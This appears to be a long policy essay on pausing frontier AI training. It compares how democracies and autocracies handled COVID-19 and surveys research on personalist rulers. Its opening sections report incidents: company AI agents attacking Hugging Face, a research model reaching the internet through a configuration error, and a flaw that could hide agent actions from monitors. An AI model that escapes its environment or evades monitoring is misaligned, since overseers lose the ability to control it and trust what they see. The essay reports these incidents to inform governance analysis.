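Only the companies themselves are known to have stopped the training of frontier models.

| Company | What stopped | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Ended after two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Restarted August 28 |
| Anthropic | Outside cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Largely restarted by September |
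| OpenAI | Training and most tool use by its most capable models, from September 20 | Resumed October 1 |
| OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved, but GPT-6.2 Astra is out |
| Anthropic | Initial training of its next model | Delayed from November to at least January |

OpenAI attributed its August pauses to its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July and to early evidence that its Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of cyber ability in the company's safety policy. It paused reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward, while it strengthened the environments where models train. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a change meant to outlast the pause. When monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they establish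 within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed for whatever it covers.

The September pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. A research model had used a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its test environments, and it fixed several previously unknown flaws that they found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research had separately found a flaw that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. The public learned on October 23 that training had restarted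 three weeks earlier.

Anthropic's delay is the only one in the table still in force. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, no incident prompted the delay, and the company may extend it if it is dissatisfied with its safety work in January. Smaller research projects continue. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that outsiders never saw the original November date and cannot check when training begins. However, Anthropic had told investors about a delay in its stock market listing prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk, so some delay is probably real.

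### The pacing letter and Amodei's essays

Each AI company worries that it will fall behind if it slows down alone. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government for help with this problem in a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026). They wanted governments to develop the technical and legal tools that a slowdown would need (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*), but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

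Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September and argued that companies must slow down now. He proposed three steps:

1. Companies give independent evaluators the same access as employees. Anthropic committed to this on its own, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits, with government involvement where necessary.
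3. Democracies seek agreement with authoritarian governments, which he expected to be much harder.

His second essay, published on November 30, set out what a law should contain. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) lists five principles. One would let officials stop the training of unsafe models as well as their release. Another would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, so that people have time to study it first. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, but the company exempts safety research and decides for itself what qualifies.

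### Are company pauses democratic governance?

Voluntary pauses are not democratic in the ordinary sense, because no voter, legislator or judge decides when they begin or end. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts Amodei's point that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race when it called for slowing down.

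Publicity explains some of this restraint. Hugging Face had already disclosed the July attack, so OpenAI could not have handled it quietly. By the time OpenAI announced its August pauses, state attorneys general were investigating. But the September pause apparently began on the day of the incident, several days before the public heard about it, so news coverage of it cannot have caused the pause, though OpenAI may have expected coverage after its experience in July.

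The law may also have influenced OpenAI's August measures, even though they were described as voluntary. OpenAI tied them partly to a threshold in its own safety plan, and California's SB 53 makes such plans binding, but no public evidence shows that the law affected the decision. A company also has its own reasons to stop agents that break into other people's computers, including avoiding lawsuits and protecting its own systems, and we cannot tell how much these mattered compared with fear of regulation.

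The biologists who paused their research in 1974 were unelected, as Amodei is, but their pause covered every laboratory in the field, and within two years a public agency had turned their conclusions into rules. The AI companies paused at different times and on their own terms, and the federal government has not made their commitments binding. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Trump rejected Amodei's proposed slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

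### Could the United States slow down alone?

The usual objection to an American slowdown is that China would take the lead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the United States cannot pause "because the Chinese won't pause."

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that if American progress slowed, Chinese progress would slow too, because Chinese companies would have less to copy. Chinese models trail by about seven months. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power, which by one estimate should put them about 13 months ahead. The same estimate attributes their shorter actual lead to distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of a better one. Chinese companies also save money by waiting for Americans to prove which techniques work.

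The effect would depend on how the United States slowed down. If American companies kept each finished model private for an extra six months, Chinese companies would wait six months longer for the best models to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. But this would not count as pacing, because American companies would still be making their private models more capable. Limits on computing power or on automated AI research would slow development itself. ChinaTalk expects such limits to shrink the American lead, though probably not eliminate it.

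Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies spend no more than 15% of their computing power on making models more capable, and that auditors check the figures. The rest could go to customers and safety research. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year.

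A year of slower AI progress may not be enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China would allow. He proposes that the United States pause first, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If talks failed, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing to China.

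The estimates of Chinese dependence are also weak. ChinaTalk acknowledges that evidence on distillation is scarce, and mtslive's *America First*, which makes a similar argument, is speculation by its own account. American companies have begun to hide their models' reasoning from users, which makes distillation harder. If that works, the American lead should grow, but a slowdown in the United States would do less to slow China. On these figures, the United States could probably slow down alone for some months, but not for years, without falling behind.

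### Where the halts came from

| Halt | Who imposed it | How long it lasted | What it did not stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Scientists | Seven months, then safety rules | Other genetic research |
| Cambridge experiments | City council | Seven months, then safety rules | Lower-risk experiments |
| Gain-of-function funding | White House | Three years | Exempted and privately funded work |
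| German nuclear power | Government, then parliament under public pressure | Still in force | Newer reactors, until 2023 at the latest |
| ChatGPT in Italy | Independent regulator | Four weeks | Training, and use through disguised locations |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Commerce Department | Under three weeks | Training |

The White House's funding pause, the first German shutdowns and the Fable suspension all relied on executive power. Autocracies have that power too, and China's government could have issued all three orders with less risk of a lawsuit. These cases are evidence that a democracy can act quickly, but not that democracy helped it do so.

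The other halts depended more on freedoms that autocracies restrict. Berg and his colleagues could raise public alarm about their own field without official permission. Cambridge's council could overrule two powerful universities, and Italy's regulator did not need the prime minister's approval. German voters kept the nuclear exit in place through three changes of governing coalition. But that public pressure took decades to build, and Merkel had been extending the reactors' lives until the Fukushima accident changed her mind.

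No court ordered any of these halts. Judges became involved only in Germany, where they protected a company from an order that officials had issued too hastily. Anthropic might have wanted the same protection in June, but the power to quickly restore users' access to a harmless model also lets courts delay an order against a dangerous one.

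## What did COVID-19 show about democracies and autocracies?

COVID-19 forced nearly every government to deal with the same danger at about the same time, so researchers can compare far more countries than they can when studying frontier AI. China hid how serious the first outbreak was, then kept deaths very low for almost three years, then dropped its controls with little preparation. Many democracies learned of the danger in January 2020 but wasted weeks. Autocracies on average reported fewer deaths, but that advantage mostly disappears when researchers instead count all deaths above the normal number.

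### SARS and the system China built after it

In November 2002, people in China's Guangdong province began falling ill with severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a new and often fatal pneumonia. Provincial officials knew of an unusual outbreak by January 2003, but China did not report it to the World Health Organization (WHO) until February 11. In early April, the health minister said Beijing was safe and had only 12 cases. Jiang Yanyong, a retired military surgeon, knew that a single army hospital in the city had 60. He wrote to two television stations, which did not use his letter. *Time* magazine then published his account. On April 20, China's leaders dismissed the health minister and Beijing's mayor, and the city's official count jumped from 37 cases to more than 300. SARS killed 774 people worldwide before governments contained it.

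China's leaders recognized that local officials had kept bad news from them, so in 2004 they introduced an online reporting system to bypass those officials. A doctor could enter a case of a dangerous infection, and the national disease control center in Beijing would see it at once.

### Wuhan, December 2019 to January 2020

When Wuhan hospitals began to see patients with an unexplained pneumonia in December 2019, city health officials stopped the new system from working by telling doctors to check with them before entering cases. National disease control officials apparently learned of the outbreak at the end of the month from documents leaked online.

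On December 30, the ophthalmologist Li Wenliang told former classmates in a private chat that seven people linked to a seafood market had SARS. The virus was actually a close relative of SARS. Police summoned him on January 3 and made him sign a reprimand for spreading false statements. State television had already announced that police had dealt with eight people for spreading rumors. Li caught the virus and died on February 7. In March a central government inquiry found the reprimand improper, and police withdrew it.

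The outbreak itself was not a secret, because Wuhan had announced 27 cases on December 31. The authorities withheld two more important facts:

- **The genome.** A government laboratory had sequenced the virus by January 2, and other laboratories needed the sequence to make tests. The next day, the National Health Commission barred laboratories from publishing anything about the virus without permission. Zhang Yongzhen's team in Shanghai finished its own sequence on January 5, and his Australian colleague Edward Holmes posted it online on January 11. The authorities closed Zhang's laboratory for "rectification" the following day.
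- **Human transmission.** Officials said for weeks that they had no clear evidence that the virus spread between people. According to documents that the Associated Press obtained, the head of the National Health Commission told provincial officials privately on January 14 that such transmission was possible. The public heard this on January 20, when the respiratory specialist Zhong Nanshan confirmed it on television.

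Subordinates hid bad news from Beijing in December, and by mid-January national officials were hiding it from the public. The government sealed off Wuhan on January 23, after about five million people had left the city. Shengjie Lai and colleagues estimated in *Nature* in 2020 that China would have had 66% fewer cases by the end of February if it had acted a week earlier, and 95% fewer if it had acted three weeks earlier.

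Li's warning was more useful in Taiwan than in Wuhan. A doctor at Taiwan's disease control agency saw it on an internet forum on December 31, and that day Taiwan began checking passengers on flights from Wuhan. Taiwan, a democracy of about 24 million people that had suffered badly from SARS, recorded seven COVID-19 deaths in 2020.

### The weeks that democracies lost

Most democracies did not act like Taiwan. *COVID-19 and democracy* (Sorsa and Kivikoski, 2023) reports that the WHO declared an international emergency on January 30 and a pandemic on March 11. Britain ordered its first lockdown on March 23, two months after Wuhan's.

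The United Kingdom's four governments acted late despite knowing the risk. Heather Hallett, the retired judge who chairs the country's public inquiry into the pandemic, said all four knew that up to 80% of people might become infected in a reasonable worst case, according to KION. She called February 2020 a "lost month." RNZ (2025) reports her finding that locking down a week earlier would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000 people. The inquiry also thought Britain might have avoided lockdown entirely if it had introduced voluntary distancing and isolation before March 16, according to the BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths*. These figures come from models, and nobody can know how people would have behaved. But any model of an infection that doubles every few days will show that a week's delay leads to many more deaths.

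China locked down Wuhan just over three weeks after its first public notice of the outbreak, while Britain locked down more than seven weeks after the WHO's emergency declaration. A week's delay probably mattered more in China, because the virus was still mostly in one city. Open information made an early response possible in Britain, but ministers still waited despite a free press, published research and television pictures of overwhelmed Italian hospitals.

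### Efficient autocracies or biased autocracies?

Early death counts seemed to favor autocracies. Gabriel Cepaluni, Michael Dorsch and Réka Branyiczki, writing for Transforming Society, estimated that more democratic countries had 71% more deaths per person in the first 100 days of the pandemic, after adjusting for exposure to the virus. This was surprising because a February 2020 analysis by *The Economist* had found that epidemics since 1960 killed a smaller share of people in democracies, according to *The determinants of COVID-19 morbidity and mortality across countries*.

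Researchers have proposed three explanations for the low counts in autocracies:

- The "efficient autocracies" hypothesis holds that the counts are roughly right. Autocracies can close cities and restrict movement without worrying about courts or voters, so fewer people catch the virus.
- The "biased autocracies" hypothesis attributes the low counts to underreporting.
- The "simply different" hypothesis attributes them to other features of autocracies, such as younger populations, which have little to do with how they are governed.

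All three could be partly true. Researchers use excess mortality to separate the first two. Excess mortality is the number of deaths from any cause above what a country would expect in normal times. If about 100,000 people usually die in a country in March and 130,000 die this March, its excess mortality is about 30,000, even if the government attributes only 5,000 deaths to COVID-19. Total deaths are harder to falsify than COVID-19 deaths because each one appears in many independent registers, as an article from the Cato Institute explains. A government can lower its COVID-19 count by, for example, excluding anyone who never had a positive test.

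Excess mortality has problems too. It includes people who died because hospitals were full, and it subtracts people whom lockdowns saved from influenza or traffic accidents. Many poor countries do not register all deaths, so Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues (2022), in *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic*, had to predict those countries' totals.

### Russia and the United States

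Russia's pandemic death toll depends heavily on the measure used. The table compares official COVID-19 deaths with the WHO's estimates of excess deaths in Russia and the United States for 2020 and 2021.

| | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 146 million | 332 million |
| Official COVID-19 deaths | About 309,000 | About 825,000 |
| Excess deaths | About 1.07 million | About 930,000 |
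| Official deaths per 100,000 people | 212 | 248 |
| Excess deaths per 100,000 people | 733 | 280 |

Russia's official COVID-19 death rate was slightly lower than that of the United States, but its excess death rate was more than two and a half times as high. The American government attributed 89% of its excess deaths to COVID-19, the same percentage that *Lessons learned and lessons missed* found for 40 industrialized countries together in the pandemic's first year. Russia's daily official count included only 29%. The Russian government did not hide everything, though, since its statistics agency later attributed more than twice as many deaths to the virus as the daily count did and kept publishing the death totals that let outsiders calculate the excess.

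A large gap between estimated and official deaths does not prove deception. *Preliminary Analysis of Excess Mortality in India During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Leffler, Lykins, et al., 2022) estimated about 199 pandemic deaths per 100,000 people in 18 Indian states by the end of August 2021, when India's official national figure was about 31. Many Indians die at home without a doctor to certify the cause, so weak state capacity could explain much of the difference. India is also hard to place in a comparison of regimes, because V-Dem has classed it as an electoral autocracy since 2017 while the Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU) calls it a flawed democracy.

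### What happens across many countries

Several studies have looked for the same pattern worldwide. *Political regime, data transparency, and COVID-19 death cases* (Annaka, 2021) used official deaths. *Does 'Data fudging' explain the autocratic advantage?* (Neumayer and Plümper, 2022) measured the gap between official and excess deaths. *Democratic quality and excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Martín-Martín, Correa and colleagues, 2024) used excess deaths alone.

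| | Annaka | Neumayer and Plümper | Martín-Martín and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 108 countries, to December 12, 2020 | 93 countries with reported total deaths, or 158 including predicted totals; March 2020 to December 2021 | 80 countries, 2020 |
| Measure of democracy | Polity and V-Dem scores | V-Dem's liberal democracy score | EIU's Democracy Index |
| Main adjustments | Data transparency, government effectiveness, reported infections, testing, strictness of rules, income, age | Reported infections, age, vaccination, income, strictness of rules, government effectiveness, season | Income, public health spending, age, overweight, temperature, globalization |
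| Result | No significant link between democracy and official deaths | Larger gap in autocracies | Fewer excess deaths in more democratic countries |

Before any adjustments, Annaka also found that democracies reported more deaths, but the link disappeared once he accounted for other differences, especially data transparency. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of government transparency was associated with about 36% more reported deaths. His transparency index measures how much economic data a government supplies to the World Bank, and its latest values were from 2010, so this finding is only indirect evidence that anyone manipulated death counts in 2020. The link with democracy could also disappear when he accounted for the share of people over 65 instead of transparency, which gives some support to the "simply different" hypothesis.

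Neumayer and Plümper tested for underreporting more directly. Among the 93 countries with the best records, the most autocratic left about 12.7 more deaths per 100,000 people unreported each month than the most democratic. In a country of 50 million, that would be about 6,350 deaths a month. The gap was smaller but still clear when they added countries whose total deaths the WHO had to predict. They suspect Azerbaijan, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Serbia, among others, of deliberate underreporting, but say their method cannot prove intent in any one country except Belarus, where they consider the fabrication obvious.

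Neumayer and Plümper also found slightly lower excess mortality in democracies, but this result was weak and not statistically significant in the larger sample. The comparison is also biased against autocracies. It matched countries with similar numbers of reported infections, so a government got no credit for preventing infections. If a government hid infections, its excess deaths would also look unusually high for the number it reported. Annaka's adjustment for reported infections creates a similar problem.

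Martín-Martín and colleagues, who did not adjust for infections, found a stronger link. Each extra point on the ten-point Democracy Index was associated with about 222 fewer excess deaths per million people (the average was 923). But only 10 of their 80 countries were authoritarian, and the index measures more than elections. An extra point for political culture, which includes public support for democracy, was associated with 327 fewer deaths per million, compared with 203 for how well the government functions and 76 for free elections. Much of the apparent benefit of democracy could therefore come from capable government and public cooperation.

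Carl Henrik Knutsen and Palina Kolvani argue in *Fighting the Disease or Manipulating the Data?* that democracy and state capacity reinforce each other, both in preventing deaths and in counting them honestly. This fits the raw data that Neumayer and Plümper present, in which excess mortality was much lower in the most democratic countries than in the middling or most autocratic ones. Most of those very democratic countries are also rich and have competent health ministries.

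These studies give good evidence that autocracies underreported deaths more than democracies did, and weaker evidence that democracies prevented more deaths. They do not support the claim that autocracies generally did better, although a few, including China before December 2022, did extremely well.

### Strict rules, compliance and trust

*Disease and democracy* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2023) compared lockdown rules with movement data from more than 130 countries. It found that autocracies imposed stricter lockdowns and relied more on contact tracing, but their residents did not cut back on travel more than people elsewhere. People in democracies complied more with the rules they had. An early version of the study, covering 111 countries, found that movement fell about 20% more sharply in democracies under the same rules, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Democracies have responded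 more effectively to COVID-19 than autocracies, study shows* (2020).

Other researchers disagree about compliance. Mauro Guillén of the Wharton School expected people in democracies to comply more because they trust their governments more, but he told Knowledge at Wharton that he found no difference over 60 days of the pandemic. He concluded that state capacity matters more than regime type. Neither study supports the idea that people in autocracies simply do as they are told.

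Trust may matter more than regime type. Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, estimated infections in 177 countries up to September 2021, allowing for differences such as income, altitude and season. They found no significant link between infections and electoral democracy, government effectiveness or official scores for pandemic preparedness. Countries where people had more trust in the government, and especially in one another, had fewer infections. If trust caused the difference, raising trust in government to at least Denmark's level in every country would have prevented about 13% of the world's infections, and doing the same for trust in other people would have prevented about 40%.

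Those estimates are highly uncertain. Trust may be correlated with something else that protects people, and about 61% of the variation in infections remained unexplained. People also may not answer survey questions about trust in government honestly in countries where criticizing it is risky, although they can more safely say whether they trust their neighbors.

The finding that capacity hardly mattered is also disputed. The Niskanen Center extended the analysis with better data on undercounted deaths and found a larger role for state capacity. In an earlier study, *Political and Social Correlates of Covid-19 Mortality*, capacity explained deaths better than a government's accountability to its citizens did.

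### Zero-COVID and how it ended

After the Wuhan outbreak, China tried to stop every new one with mass testing, compulsory quarantine, local lockdowns and nearly closed borders, a policy known as zero-COVID. It worked for a long time. The official death toll rose only from about 4,600 in April 2020 to about 5,200 in early December 2022. The true figures were probably somewhat higher, but Bollyky and colleagues estimated that only one person in 1,000 in China had caught the virus by September 2021, compared with 433 in 1,000 worldwide.

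The Omicron variant, which spread much faster, made the policy more expensive and less reliable in 2022. The authorities confined most of Shanghai's 25 million people to their homes for about two months that spring. Chinese leaders also had clear warnings of what would happen if the policy failed:

- An Omicron wave in Hong Kong killed about 9,000 people in early 2022, mostly older people who had not been fully vaccinated.
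- In May, researchers mainly at Fudan University in Shanghai published a forecast that an uncontrolled wave could kill about 1.55 million people in mainland China. They recommended vaccinating older people and stocking antiviral drugs.
- The same month, the WHO's director-general said that zero-COVID was not sustainable. Chinese censors removed his remarks from social media.

China did not use the remaining months well. By late November, only about 40% of people over 80 had received a booster. A fire in Urumqi then killed ten people, and many Chinese believed that lockdown barriers had slowed the victims' escape. Protests spread to several cities. On December 7 the government dropped most of its rules, just as winter was starting. The protests were probably not the only reason, since outbreaks were already growing out of control and local governments were short of money for testing.

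The wave that followed was enormous, but nobody knows exactly how many people it killed. The government reported about 60,000 hospital deaths between December 8 and January 12, and about 83,000 by early February. At first it counted only people who died of respiratory failure caused by the virus. A 2023 study in *JAMA Network Open* by Hong Xiao and colleagues used obituaries from three universities and internet searches about funerals to estimate 1.87 million excess deaths in two months, with a plausible range of 710,000 to 4.43 million. University staff are also not typical of the population. Zhejiang province later published, then took down, figures showing that cremations in the first quarter of 2023 were about 70% higher than a year earlier.

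Even so, zero-COVID as a whole probably saved many lives. The central estimate of 1.87 million deaths equals about 133 per 100,000 people, less than half the American excess death rate in 2020 and 2021. China would have done worse than the United States only if the true toll were near the top of the range. But the policy had given China almost three years to prepare for the virus, and a better exit could have saved perhaps hundreds of thousands of people.

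### New Zealand, Singapore and Britain

New Zealand also tried to eliminate the virus, but it abandoned the policy in time. After failing to stop a Delta outbreak that began in August 2021, the government announced in October that it would phase out elimination. It tied the easing of restrictions to vaccination, and by mid-December about 90% of people aged 12 and over had received two doses. Omicron began to spread widely only in February 2022, and the border reopened in stages that year. Total deaths from 2020 to 2022 were close to the normal level. A royal commission later criticized some vaccine mandates as too broad or too long, so the government did not correct every mistake promptly.

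Free elections and open debate may have helped New Zealand, because ministers had to explain in public when the restrictions would end. But New Zealand is a group of islands with five million people, and Singapore made a similar transition without being a democracy. Singapore's government said in mid-2021 that it would learn to live with the virus, and it vaccinated most of its people first. Bollyky and colleagues estimated that it had the lowest death rate per infection in the world. Singapore's very capable state seems to have mattered more here than regime type.

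Britain had more political freedom than Singapore but repeated its own mistake of locking down late. In September 2020 government scientists recommended a short lockdown to stop a second wave. Prime Minister Boris Johnson waited until November, and England needed another lockdown in January. According to Outlook India's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry*, Britain's Covid inquiry called the failure to learn from the first wave "inexcusable" and criticized a "toxic and chaotic" culture at the top of government. Britain corrected course through vaccination, which it began in December 2020, earlier than almost any other country.

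China has not allowed an inquiry like Britain's, which questioned former ministers in public, published their private messages and blamed the government. But the British inquiry did not report on the government's early decisions until November 2025, more than five years later, so its findings can help correct mistakes only in the next pandemic.

### How far the comparison applies to AI

The reporting failures are the part of the pandemic record most relevant to AI. The disease-reporting system China built after SARS had fast computers and short deadlines, but someone in Wuhan still had to decide to report a case. China's newer rule requiring serious cybersecurity incidents to be reported within four hours has the same weakness, because a company can decide that an AI agent's escape was not serious, or not an incident. AI incidents also have no equivalent of a death register. Researchers could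 expose Russia's undercount of COVID-19 deaths because families, cemeteries and local offices recorded deaths for their own reasons, but if an AI agent misbehaves inside a laboratory, the developer may hold the only record.

A virus is also easier to notice than a dangerous AI model, which may harm nobody until someone misuses it. A virus makes people ill in many places, and any hospital with its genome can test for it. Doctors in Wuhan, unlike AI engineers, did not work for a company that profited from the danger, and Taiwan could prepare on the basis of a single leaked message.

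The most important difference between COVID-19 and AI is that every government wanted COVID-19 to disappear. When Chinese leaders finally accepted that the virus was spreading, they had no reason to protect it and shut down a city of 11 million people. China's performance in 2020 and 2021 is therefore poor evidence that it would halt AI, an industry its leaders want to succeed. Its refusal to prepare an exit from zero-COVID may be a better guide to how it would treat a favored policy. Officials had presented the low death toll as proof that their system was superior, so admitting that the policy needed to change would have been embarrassing. China has also promised to put AI into nearly every industry, and its leaders could have the same difficulty changing course.

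The findings on compliance and trust apply less well to AI. Lockdowns needed the cooperation of millions of people, many of whom could visit a friend without being caught. A pause in frontier training would involve only a few companies, so a government could enforce it without public trust. Trust would matter more if a government asked people to give up AI products they already used.

Governments also had several chances to respond to COVID-19. New Zealand had watched other countries for 18 months before it changed its policy, and even Britain could try again after a bad wave. The AI incidents of 2026 may be similar warnings, but a loss of control over a very capable system might not leave anyone another chance to respond.

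If the virus escaped from a laboratory, the pandemic's origin would be the closest parallel to an AI disaster. A WHO advisory group reported in June 2025 that the available evidence favored a natural spillover from animals, but said it could not investigate or exclude a laboratory accident because China had not supplied the information it requested. Whether or not the virus came from a laboratory, a government that suspected one of its own AI laboratories of causing a disaster would have similar reasons to withhold its records.

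## How much depends on the leader and the limits on the leader's power?

Singapore and China are both autocracies, but Singapore prepared its people for the end of strict COVID-19 rules and China did not. Because governments of the same type can behave differently, some political scientists consider not only elections but also whether anyone can restrain the ruler. Their studies suggest that rulers whom nobody can restrain start more conflicts and seek nuclear weapons more often. Such rulers probably also affect economic growth more, for better or worse.

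### Who holds power in an autocracy

Much of this research builds on work by the political scientist Barbara Geddes. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) classifies 280 autocratic regimes by who controls policy, picks the leaders and commands the security forces. A party held these powers in the Soviet Union, a group of senior officers held them in Argentina from 1976 to 1983, and royal families hold them in monarchies. In a personalist regime, one person holds all three. Idi Amin was a general who took power in Uganda in a coup, but his regime counts as personalist because his fellow officers had little say over him.

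Whether others in the regime can remove the leader can matter more than the lack of free elections, which all autocracies share. In October 1964, leaders of the Soviet Communist Party voted Nikita Khrushchev out of office, partly because they saw him as erratic. Nobody in Uganda could vote Idi Amin out, and he fell in 1979 only because he had invaded Tanzania, whose army then drove him out.

Removing a bad ruler does not guarantee a better system. Geddes and colleagues found that about half of all regime changes replaced one autocracy with another.

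The categories work less well when a leader takes over a party from within. Geddes's earlier classification treats the Soviet Union under Stalin and China under Mao as party regimes, though neither party could restrain its leader by the end of his rule. Researchers studying how much one person matters therefore often measure the leader's own power instead of using these categories.

### Conflicts and nuclear weapons

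Jessica Weeks's *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012) sorts autocracies by whether insiders could punish the leader and whether those insiders were civilians or officers, then compares how often each kind started a military dispute with another country. Civilian regimes with powerful insiders started disputes no more often than democracies did, while personalist rulers and military juntas started them more often.

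The result for juntas is important because a junta's leader does face limits. But the officers who could restrain him tend to be more willing to use force. Limits on a leader therefore reduce a danger only if the people who enforce them want to avoid it. If China's Politburo could overrule Xi Jinping on AI, it might order faster development.

Nuclear weapons are a closer parallel to AI, since in both cases a government has to decide whether to build a dangerous technology. Earlier studies had mostly found that democracies and autocracies were about equally likely to seek nuclear weapons. In *Making It Personal*, Way and Weeks (2014) argue that those studies missed an effect because they treated all autocracies as one group. Way and Weeks measured personalism with eight questions, such as whether high office depended on the leader's favor and whether the leader personally controlled the security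 forces.

In a 2012 draft covering 1946 to 2009, Way and Weeks found that personalist regimes were trying to get nuclear weapons in 7% of their years, compared with 2.1% for all other regimes, including democracies. With another set of dates for the programs, the figures were 5.4% and 2.7%. After they adjusted for income, military resources and the number of neighboring countries, the odds of seeking nuclear weapons were about five or six times as high in personalist regimes as in others.

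Personalist regimes might take longer to build a bomb, which would add years to their total. Libya's program lasted from 1970 to 2003 and never produced one. Way and Weeks therefore also analyzed only the starts of programs, and estimated that a personalist regime was about two and a half times as likely as others to start one in a given year. That estimate is less certain because it rests on only 17 program starts. Another possible explanation is that the kind of person who destroys every rival institution also tends to want nuclear weapons, in which case new limits on such a leader might have less effect than one would expect from the figures.

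Democracies have also built nuclear weapons, including the United States, Britain and France, but Way and Weeks give a reason why personalist rulers would want them more. A ruler who fears a coup is afraid to build a strong army, because its generals might turn on him. Saddam Hussein, for example, restricted communication even among his senior officers. A nuclear program deters foreign enemies while giving the new power to scientists, who are much less likely to overthrow him.

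Advanced AI could appeal to a personalist ruler because autonomous weapons and automated surveillance would let him defend himself with fewer soldiers and police officers who might refuse an order. That gives him a motive to accept risks that a party leader with loyal generals might avoid. It complicates Max Tegmark's claim that autocrats will hold AI back to protect their own power, because some forms of AI would help them keep it.

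### What happens when a leader dies

A leader's effect is hard to measure because leaders often lose power when things are already going badly. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying 57 leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents between 1945 and 2000. The timing of these deaths does not depend on the economy, so if growth changes sharply afterward, the change of leader is a likely cause. They compared average growth in the five years before each death with the five years after, and checked whether the change was unusual for that country.

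Jones and Olken found that economic growth changed more than chance would explain after autocrats died, but they detected no effect when democratic leaders died. In Mozambique, the economy shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel, who died in a plane crash in 1986, and grew by 2.4% a year afterward. Among autocracies, the effect was much stronger in those without a legislature, and there was no detectable effect in those with political parties. Dividing 57 deaths into so many groups leaves few in each, so the findings about parties and legislatures are only suggestive. A party doesn't always restrain a leader either. China's, for example, did not stop Mao from removing Peng Dehuai when he warned of famine.

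Later studies disagree about whether autocrats matter more. Berry and Fowler's *Leadership or luck?* (2021) used a different statistical test and also found significant effects of political leaders, particularly outside democracies. William Easterly and Steven Pennings's *Leader Value Added* (2020) tried to estimate each leader's own contribution to growth. It found that few leaders had a statistically significant effect, and that those in non-democracies were no more likely to have one. The results may be compatible, because growth varies so much from year to year that researchers might detect an effect across many leaders without being able to tell which ones caused it.

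Jones and Olken also found that growth did not rise or fall on average after a leader died, because some countries had lost a good leader and others a bad one. If AI policy worked the same way, an unconstrained leader would be about as likely to handle AI risk well as badly, so it matters what pushes such leaders toward caution or recklessness.

### What a leader stands to gain or lose

Leaders have to satisfy the people who can remove them. An American president must worry about voters and Congress, while Khrushchev had to worry about a few dozen colleagues. Colleagues can act faster than voters and may know more, since they see secret reports. But they will probably care less about a danger that falls mainly on people outside the leadership.

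Losing office is also far more dangerous for some leaders than for others. Khrushchev retired on a pension, whereas soldiers shot Nicolae Ceauşescu. A ruler who expects to die if he falls may accept a small risk of national disaster to avoid a large risk of losing power. For example, his security chief might offer him an untested AI system that could find plotters in the army. A president facing retirement can wait for safety tests, but a ruler who expects a coup next week probably won't.

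Advisers matter especially in AI because few politicians can judge a model for themselves. Way and Weeks describe personalist rulers giving important jobs to relatives, as Saddam Hussein did, or to people with no following of their own, as Ethiopia's emperor Haile Selassie did. Such appointees depend completely on the ruler, so they have little reason to tell him that his favorite project is dangerous. Elected leaders also appoint loyalists, but in most democracies a legislature or a professional civil service limits whom they can choose, and an adviser who resigns can usually speak to the press.

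### Does a secure autocrat plan further ahead?

The best argument for autocracy on this question is that a secure autocrat can expect to rule for a long time. The economist Mancur Olson compared rulers to bandits. A bandit passing through a village takes everything, but one who plans to stay leaves the villagers enough to plant next year's crop, because he wants to rob them again. A secure autocrat may look after a country for the same reason, while an elected leader can leave problems to a successor.

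If the risk of an AI catastrophe is 1% a year, the chance of one is about 4% over a four-year term and about 18% over 20 years. A ruler who expects to stay for 20 years therefore has more personal reason to reduce the risk than a leader elected for four. The elected leader's voters will still be alive after the term ends, but Healy and Malhotra found no sign that American voters reward spending on prevention.

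However, a ruler who expects to govern for 20 years would also enjoy the benefits of dominant AI for most of that time, so he may be more tempted to race as well as more afraid of disaster. Olson's bandit doesn't face this conflict because he gains nothing by starving the village.

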